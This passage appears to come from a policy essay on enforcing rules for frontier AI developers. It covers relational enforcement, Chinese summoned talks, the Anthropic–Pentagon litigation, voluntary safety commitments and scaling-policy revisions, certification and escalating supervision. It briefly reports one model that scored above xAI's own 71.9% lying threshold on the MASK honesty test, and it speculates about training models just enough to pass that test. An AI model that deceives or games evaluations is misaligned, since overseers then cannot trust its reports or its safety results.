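Formal powers can undermine a relationship as well. Good standing is worth only what a developer would lose without it. Suppose lawmakers replace a slow, discretionary review with a quick standard procedure, so that a developer out of favour is only €8 million a quarter worse off. Even with perfect detection, the relationship is then worth €152 million, so the developer would break it to gain €200 million. The new procedure may be fairer and cheaper, but the developer no longer has a reason to mention faults that the procedure doesn't cover.

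In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that formal pay contracts can either support or undermine informal promises. An employer can use a formal contract to reward something measurable, such as sales, and a discretionary bonus to reward what only a manager can judge. When the formal measure is mediocre, using it lets the employer promise a smaller discretionary bonus, which is less tempting to withhold. When the formal measure is nearly perfect, an employer that breaks its promise can still do well with the formal contract alone, so employees don't believe the promise. By the same reasoning, a regulator that can find out nearly everything through formal demands has little to lose by betraying a developer's confidence.

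The limited field evidence mostly favours the view that rule-based and relational enforcement support each other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger reported in 2002 that, among companies buying information services, more detailed contracts were associated with closer cooperation. In 1991 Scholz compared how American states enforced workplace safety law and concluded that enforcement did more to reduce injuries where agencies and companies cooperated. Neither study fully rules out the possibility that well-run firms and states are simply better at both.

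The theory also predicts that buyers will rely more on relationships where quality is hard to measure, because a court couldn't check it. Petersen and Elston tested this in Danish local and regional government in *Using computational methods to distinguish formal and relational enforcement clauses*. They collected 10,174 contracts from 2021 to 2025, drew 500 at random, and had a language model label the enforcement clauses. It labeled 82.0% as formal, meaning they depend on the threat of going to court, 15.6% as relational, and 2.3% as both. The difficulty of measuring quality explained about 0.3% of the variation in this mix, and the degree to which a purchase required investments that would be useless elsewhere explained almost none.

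The Danish result counts only slightly against the theory. Petersen and Elston call it preliminary because they had not finished validating the labels, and they have yet to test whether formal and relational clauses strengthen or replace each other. They also studied the wording of contracts, whereas Macaulay's point was that people often behave quite differently from their paperwork. The most common relational clauses concerned extending or renewing the contract, which a regulator can't offer.

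### Summoned talks in China

In the cases so far, the company could decide whether the relationship was worth keeping. The same inequality can hold for a less attractive reason, which is that the state is strong enough to ruin the company.

Chinese regulators often call companies in for talks, known as *yuetan*, where officials list what they dislike and expect the company to correct it, without first having to establish a breach. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and the managers of Ant Group, his payments company. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021, days after the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, officials called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their conduct. The companies published pledges to comply. Alibaba had already accepted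 its fine and said publicly that it was grateful for the government's regulation.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whose works include *High Wire* (2024), writes that Chinese companies rarely fight regulators in court, where they would have little chance, and that agencies can use the state press to damage a company's reputation and share price before deciding anything. Companies that ignore informal advice risk penalties. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although officials had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, the internet regulator ordered its app out of the app stores, and a fine of about 8 billion yuan followed a year later.

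In terms of the condition, *v* is so large for these companies that even a small chance of being noticed makes them comply. The weakness is that the state's promises are unreliable. Zhang describes a policy that swings from years of laxity to a sudden crackdown and then to reassurance, as in 2022, when investors had fled and growth had slowed. A company that can't count on staying in favour has less reason to try to earn it. It will do what officials ask today, but may also take what profit it can before the next swing. The retreat of 2022 suggests that the government also had something to lose, so the arrangement is relational, though lopsided.

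### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States, where companies do sue, has tested the same imbalance. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, not its regulator, but it used public powers when a contract negotiation failed.

This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though the company could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous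 warfare.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

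The Pentagon argues that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. An internal memo written to justify the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war. It also complained about the company's conduct in the press and about an unnamed executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a vendor of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

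Anthropic argues that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It believes the government punished it for airing the disagreement.

Two courts have come to different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misused a statute aimed at adversaries. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and was relying instead on a lack of "trust".

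On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a second statute that the Pentagon had invoked in parallel. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this statute does not require a bad motive, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority excused as harmless error the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's procedures before excluding Anthropic.

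Both rulings remain in force, so Lin's injunction blocks one designation while the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts under the other. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

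The theory explains some of this, since the Pentagon had little to lose by ending the relationship. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and by September 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from the company, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

No single official could make promises for the whole government. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat, the White House was discussing working with the company on a newer model, Mythos. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite remarks by the Commerce Secretary.

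For a threat to work, the regulator must also drop it if the company complies. Lin read one government filing as conceding that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment just by accepting the terms on 27 February. If that reading is right, the threat gave the company no reason to accept them.

Considering only money, Anthropic still seems to have had good reason to yield. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions. It may have expected the courts to intervene, and Lin did issue a preliminary injunction within a month. It may also have meant what it said about its founding purpose, or have worried about its staff and public reputation. The simple condition omits all of these factors unless someone assigns them a monetary value.

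Other developers' terms bear on whether the quarrel was really about the contract. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon accepted such limits from OpenAI, then trust or resentment mattered more than the terms. But a company's summary is weak evidence of what a contract says, and weaker evidence of who decides whether the military has violated the limits.

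### Trust, fear and arbitrary power

A company can satisfy the condition *G* ≤ *v·d*/(1−*d*) either because an official has treated it decently for years or because she could destroy it. The two cases differ in what happens if the relationship breaks down. In the hospital-network case, a company that lost its standing would still be treated lawfully, though slowly and with suspicion. Ant, Didi and Anthropic had reason to fear something worse.

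Fear can quickly produce visible obedience, such as a signed clause or a withdrawn app. It is much worse at producing candour, which a regulator of frontier AI most needs from the relationship, because a company that expects ruin for a mistake will hide it. In the Anthropic case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of the technology. They were supporting one side, but their concern fits the theory that fear discourages candour.

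Law can limit arbitrary use of the state's power by guaranteeing every company some minimum protection, whatever officials think of it. Lin held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from its private customers. The appeals court gave companies less protection. On its reading, the Pentagon may exclude a well-meaning supplier if it reasonably sees a risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that this reading exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Thayer would answer that a company remains free to decline the business.

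Courts also work slowly. Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's order and couldn't bring back work that had already gone to competitors. Her order left the Pentagon free not to use Claude, so a company that wins such a case can still lose the customer.

Courts never review most of what makes up *v*. A judge can strike down a ban or a large fine, but no company will sue because an official has started answering its letters in six weeks instead of one. Only the agency itself can control this kind of treatment, for example by requiring officials to record why they have taken a company out of good standing and by letting the company complain to someone else in the agency.

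## Reputation and the record of voluntary safety commitments

A developer can lose the goodwill of others besides its regulator. Reputation works as a penalty when people learn that a company has broken its word and withhold something it wants. Customers can take their business elsewhere, researchers can turn down job offers, investors can demand better terms, and officials can stop giving the company the benefit of the doubt. None of them has to prove a breach in court, so they can in principle punish conduct that no law covers. Frontier developers made most of their early promises about catastrophic risk voluntarily, which left reputation as the main penalty for breaking them.

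### When a broken promise costs something

A company faces little or no reputational penalty for breaking a promise unless the promise was clear enough for outsiders to agree on whether the company kept it. Outsiders must also find out about the breach, and some of them must care and have another supplier or employer to go to.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with €30 billion in yearly turnover can again gain €200 million by skipping an evaluation, but this time it has only promised to run it. There is a 30% chance that the public finds out, and a 50% chance that people then agree the company broke its promise. Customers who bring in a fifth of its sales care about broken promises, and half of them can switch to a developer they trust more, so the company could lose €3 billion in sales. With a combined chance of 15%, the expected loss is €450 million, which exceeds the €200 million gain,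 so it runs the evaluation. If the customers who care bring in only 5% of sales, the expected loss falls to about €112 million and it skips the evaluation. Lost sales overstate lost profit, so the real deterrent would be weaker in both cases.

The share of customers who care about a breach is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. There is better evidence on whether developers' promises are clear and whether outsiders can see when they are broken.

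### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws before release, to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

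Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

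The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws, and half scored zero. That low score is odd, because a reward for reporting flaws attracts nobody unless the company advertises it.

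A company that scored zero did not necessarily break its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A careful company may also have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are misleading too. The average score for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, was 92%, partly because companies with no models that generate sound or images passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

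Published documents are the right evidence for judging reputation, because customers and journalists mostly see nothing else. When a company discloses nothing, they can't tell whether it kept its word. Vague promises, such as "protecting children", also make this harder to judge. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments despite using the same documents, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on such wording. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them. OpenAI had the top score but lost a point for failing to report its models' limitations adequately.

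### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks, with risk thresholds that trigger stated safeguards. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within a few months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks by March 2026. If that count is complete, at least four of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul still had none.

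Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI published in February 2025 a draft safety policy made up mostly of placeholders, and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to such policies.

In the August version, xAI made an unusually clear promise not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. A later general-purpose model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The limit may have made xAI's models more honest, or the company may have trained this one just enough to pass.

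Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, that classification seemed to require safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. That same month Google released a much-improved version of its Deep Think mode without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google said the system ran on an older model it had already evaluated. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

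The Midas Project campaigns against weak safety policies, so its reading of an unclear case deserves some caution. But the disputes show how much work people must do before they can impose a reputational penalty. A customer who wanted to punish OpenAI would have had to read page 29 of a safety report and decide what "long-range autonomy" means.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise in the industry in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

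Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to testing its models against capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3, including stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were inadequate, it promised to replace the model with a weaker one or, where theft was the danger, to delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

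A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, the exception had covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, so the company had already widened it.

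Anthropic made smaller retreats before the major one. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the month the company first activated ASL-3 safeguards, and no longer required those safeguards to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned an early promise about the next level, ASL-4. The company's version-history page didn't highlight that change, although a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it.

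On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Required safeguards aren't ready** | Restrict or withdraw the model and pause training | No general promise to pause |
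| **Safeguards for much more capable models** | Anthropic must have them, though it had defined few of them | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
| **Less careful rivals** | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic promises delays only if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals have strong safeguards |
| **Public reporting** | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a public list of safety goals |

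Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised that the Risk Reports would cover some models it uses only in-house and would explain why it considered the benefits worth the risks. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the company has cut important information from the public version.

The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that powerful, and only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a convincing case for its safety. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met, which leaves outsiders very little to hold it to.

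Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an April update clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit. Another update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company's board consults, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same overall structure.

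### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might have been impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

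The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. Gallagher reports that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, a company has a reason not to find dangers if it must penalize itself for finding them. Karnofsky also argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely years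 in advance, and he prefers ambitious goals that staff can reach.

Critics reply that people relied on the old promise. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking its word later, but says it still broke promises and should face consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had earlier rebuked a critic for doubting this, saying the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Habryka argues that such assurances helped staff justify working at a company that was racing to build dangerous technology. He also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

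Anthropic can answer that its policy always allowed revisions and contained an exception for reckless rivals. But Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. That impression matters more for its reputation than the policy's actual terms, because recruits and supporters acted on it. If a company can gain goodwill from a promise and later drop the promise without penalty, outsiders have no reason to believe its next one.

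Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's new policy but became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company wouldn't have kept. They worry, though, that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Doing so under the old policy would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. Admitting to a high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway probably wouldn't provoke the same reaction.

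So far the change has not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Weeks later, the company's yearly revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion, though fast growth could hide the loss of some customers. Any effect on its reputation is also hard to isolate, because Hegseth issued his ultimatum to Anthropic on the day it published version 3.0, and the company's refusal two days later earned it credit even with thezvi.

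### Competition and the law

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarises their argument, frontier developers depend on investors and computing suppliers who won't tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. If so, investors may punish a company for keeping those promises.

Competition also weakens the penalty that customers can impose. Suppose a pause would cost the hypothetical developer €3 billion, and openly dropping its promise would cost it the same amount in lost sales, on the more generous assumption about its customers. If a rival then drops its own promise, pausing costs the developer more, because the rival gains customers while the developer waits. Breaking the promise also costs it less, because customers who care about safety have one fewer careful company to move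 to. Each company that drops its promise therefore makes it easier for the next to do the same.

A company can also rewrite a promise before having to keep it. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* compares this to a brake that works only while the driver consents, and proposes that someone outside the company should be able to stop a release.

Defenders of voluntary promises can reasonably reply that promises can change behaviour and law before they fail. Anthropic says it developed better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard. It also says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that the principles behind these policies informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. This account serves Anthropic's interests, but Williams and Freund also regard the companies' frameworks as a foundation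 for these laws.

The laws have adopted the form of the voluntary promises more than their strictest terms. Gallagher points out that lawmakers largely left companies to write their own frameworks and check their own compliance, and that nothing stops a company from weakening its framework later. Lawmakers can turn a voluntary promise into a duty only if the promise is still in place when they act. Anthropic's pledge to pause was unlikely to become law after the company called it unworkable for a single developer.

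### Certification as a reward

A government could strengthen the reputational incentive by attaching a legal benefit to good conduct. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose to be overseen by private bodies that the government authorises. These bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certification would protect developers from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over what users do with their models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking developers. Ball prefers this to a central regulator because he doubts that traditional government bodies can adapt quickly enough.

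Certification would solve some of the problems with voluntary promises. The certifier would decide what the developer had to do and look for breaches inside the company. Customers wouldn't have to read safety reports or care about them. Suppose misuse claims would cost the hypothetical developer an average of €150 million a year, and a certifier that discovered a skipped evaluation would withdraw the certificate for three years. Losing the certificate would then cost €450 million. If the certifier caught half of such breaches, the expected loss would be €225 million, slightly more than the €200 million gain.

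The greatest danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. A body that readily withdrew certificates would lose clients to one that didn't, so the government would have to be willing to remove a certifier's authorisation. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Anthropic has faced a small version of this problem, and says in its own policy that outside reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on companies like itself for revenue. It also says that no well-established organisations yet do this kind of review, which suggests that a certification scheme would have few competent certifiers at first.

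A certificate can also rest on a weak standard. Gallagher argues that auditing does little good if companies write themselves easy rules, and points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

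The value of the reward also depends on how courts treat developers without a certificate. If judges rarely hold developers responsible for their users' crimes, protection from such claims is worth little and few developers will apply. If judges often do, the protection is valuable, but victims bear more of the losses. For example, a hospital whose network was disabled by attackers using a certified model could sue the attackers, if it could find them, but not the developer that had missed the flaw.

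## Escalating penalties and continuous supervision

A certifier that can withdraw a valuable certificate has both a working relationship with a developer and a way to penalize it. Public regulators have long combined the two in other ways. Some are lenient with every company at first and become harsher with those that don't cooperate. Others keep officials in close contact with a company, give them access to almost everything, and trust them to judge when to step in.

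### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known design for enforcement that starts gently is the pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). An agency does most of its work at the wide base, where officials try to persuade companies to comply, and uses each harsher measure less often than the one below it. The book's example has six levels and would suit workplace safety or nursing homes.

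| Level | Ayres and Braithwaite's example | AI Office, for general-purpose models | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Informal talks | Possible informally |
| 2 | Warning letter | Formal request for information | Possible informally |
| 3 | Civil fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| 4 | Criminal prosecution | None | None |
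| 5 | Temporary shutdown | Restriction of a model | None |
| 6 | Permanent loss of licence | Withdrawal or recall of a model | None |

California's pyramid stops at the third level, with a fine too small to deter a large developer.

Officials move between levels by tit for tat, the strategy that Scholz recommended. They begin at the base, go up a level if the company doesn't respond, and come down once it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite want officials to give the company plenty of warning and enough time to put things right before each step up. Scholz's agency could only be flexible or strict, while theirs has several degrees of strictness. Escalation helps against companies that stall. In a 1985 model by Langbein and Kerwin, a company that resisted at first could often negotiate a delay and a cheaper deal, which made resisting worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile if the penalty grows while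 the company holds out.

Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a mining inspectorate that prefers punishment will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishing first also offends people who meant to comply, and it teaches companies to hunt for loopholes, which lawmakers then close with more specific rules. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, and he met nursing-home managers who agreed to expensive changes because the law required them, even in places where nobody ever prosecuted. He accepts that some of his interviewees were flattering themselves, but not all of them were. On this account, persuasion matters most where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as is arguably the case with frontier AI.

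Managers also tell friendly inspectors more. In coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite often saw a manager take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on it. A head of safety at an AI developer who has lost an argument about a launch date could use an official in the same way.

### Why the top of the pyramid matters

Some companies will exploit an official who only talks. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore claim that the harsher an agency's final measure is, the less often the agency will have to use it, because companies will settle while officials are still using persuasion. They call such an agency a "benign big gun". In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could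 take over a commercial bank. But the study couldn't measure how well these agencies achieved their goals, and an agency may not use its powers because it is timid.

A regulator needs smaller penalties as well as a severe final one. If an agency can only take a television station off the air, the station knows that this won't happen over a minor breach. The AI Office would have a similar problem if it could only recall a model that thousands of businesses use. Its power to restrict a model helps because it could perhaps limit the model to existing customers until the developer fixed a fault.

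An agency can also bluff about its penalties, at least for a while. Keith Hawkins found in the 1980s that British water-pollution inspectors described prosecution as dreadful, although the courts imposed trivial fines. The bluff depended on companies not testing it. It would probably be less effective against frontier developers, because they have excellent lawyers and anyone can read the maximum fine in SB 53.

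Punishment costs the agency less if the company helps carry it out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil and the stockbroker E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who published reports on the companies' misconduct. A developer that skipped an evaluation might likewise pay for an outside review if the alternative were a restriction on its model.

The pyramid suits harms that build up slowly. Officials can spend months talking to a polluting factory because each extra week does limited damage. A developer that is about to release a dangerous model, or that guards its weights badly, could do irreversible harm while officials are still issuing warnings. Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, *Responsive regulation*, calls starting low a presumption, which suggests that officials can start higher when the danger is great. Baldwin and Black (2007) object in *Really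 Responsive Regulation* that regulators should respond to more than a company's attitude, including how it operates and understands its situation. A developer may be willing to comply but not know how to make its model refuse a cleverly worded request, and a larger fine won't solve that problem.

### Trusted and watched companies

The economist Winston Harrington showed in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) how escalation can help an agency enforce its rules even when the law keeps fines low. The agency sorts companies into two groups. Inspectors rarely visit the trusted group and fine its members little or nothing. A company caught breaking the rules moves to the watched group, where inspections are frequent and fines are higher, and it can leave only after an inspector finds it complying.

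Suppose compliance costs a company €10 million a quarter. Each quarter, inspectors visit a trusted company with a probability of 10% and don't fine it. They visit a watched company with a probability of 50% and fine it €5 million for a breach. The expected fine for a watched company is only €2.5 million a quarter, so by Becker's formula it should never comply. But a watched company that complies has a 50% chance each quarter of returning to the trusted group. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of the fines for breaking the rule indefinitely in the watched group is €50 million. If the company instead complies until it returns to the trusted group, breaks the rule until an inspector catches it and sends it back, and repeats this cycle, the present value of its costs is about €47 million. It therefore complies while it is watched. If it could not return to the trusted group, the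 fine would have to be €20 million to make it comply.

In this example the company still breaks the rule whenever inspectors trust it, which is five quarters out of six. The agency could raise compliance to half the time by releasing a watched company after only one in five clean inspections, but the fine would then have to exceed €12 million, because each clean inspection would be less likely to lead to release. Partial compliance is useful when the harm is smoke, since half the smoke does roughly half the damage, but much less useful when a single unevaluated model could cause a disaster.

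If close inspection delayed releases and so cost the company more than about €55 million a quarter, the company would comply even in the trusted group, to avoid being moved out of it. The hypothetical AI developer takes in €55 million in about 16 hours, so even a short delay might be enough.

### Does escalation work?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air-pollution law in much this way. It designates the worst and most persistent offenders as high-priority violators, which brings more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines. A plant can leave the group only after resolving every outstanding violation. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the value of this approach in *Escalation of Scrutiny*.

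One example is a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a valve that should have been open was closed, and the leak that followed released benzene, so the refinery became a high-priority violator. A minor release the next year would normally have brought a modest fine, but regulators doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

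Blundell and colleagues analyzed seven years of records on nearly all industrial plants in highly polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. They used the plants' decisions to invest or wait to estimate how much inspections, fines, the designation and new equipment cost different plants. They then simulated a system that ignored a plant's history. Under that system, the damage from pollution would have been 164% higher if regulators had collected the same total in fines. Keeping the damage at its actual level would have required 519% more in fines.

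These figures come from a model that assumes plants weigh future costs rationally, so they are somewhat uncertain, but the effect is large enough that much of it would probably remain if plants were less rational. Politics, bankruptcy law and legal ceilings limit fines on these plants, as they do for AI developers. The main difference is that a refinery can buy equipment that stops a leak, while a developer may have no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model.

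Evidence on the full pyramid is thinner, partly because officials don't seem to follow it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked companies how they and an enforcement agency had reacted to each other during an investigation. They found little tit for tat. Where it occurred, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved companies' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. When officials took a more conciliatory approach, aimed at repairing harm and relationships, companies' attitudes improved but there was no clear change in their behaviour.

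Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed, interviewed and surveyed Dutch food inspectors and found that they used different styles in comparable cases. Businesses also tended to experience inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. This matters for the theory because a company that takes a friendly question as a threat is not really at the base of the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, concludes that inspectors will be inconsistent and show favouritism unless they get guidance or training in handling the extra discretion that responsive regulation gives them. A few officials dealing with a few AI developers could compare their approaches more easily than a national food inspectorate can.

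### What supervisors do

Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors' information rights let them read a company's internal documents, sit in on its meetings and question staff at any level, without first suspecting a breach. Their discretion lets them decide how to respond to what they learn, from offering informal advice to delaying a product. Broad information rights involve some discretion anyway, because an official who can ask for anything has to choose what to ask for.

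In an essay on LessWrong, Michael Bennett describes what he calls dedicated continuous supervision. Officials monitor a company all the time instead of at fixed intervals, and the same officials concentrate on one company until they know it well. He argues that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with industries that are complex, fast-moving and dangerous.

The largest American banks are already supervised continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important banking groups. The banks sent in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors met regularly with everyone from board members to specialists. Supervisors mostly checked whether a bank had sound ways of managing its own risks, and examined the underlying data when a question was especially important or an answer looked incomplete. The US nuclear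 regulator goes further and gives its inspectors offices inside power plants, while British bank supervisors work mostly from their own offices.

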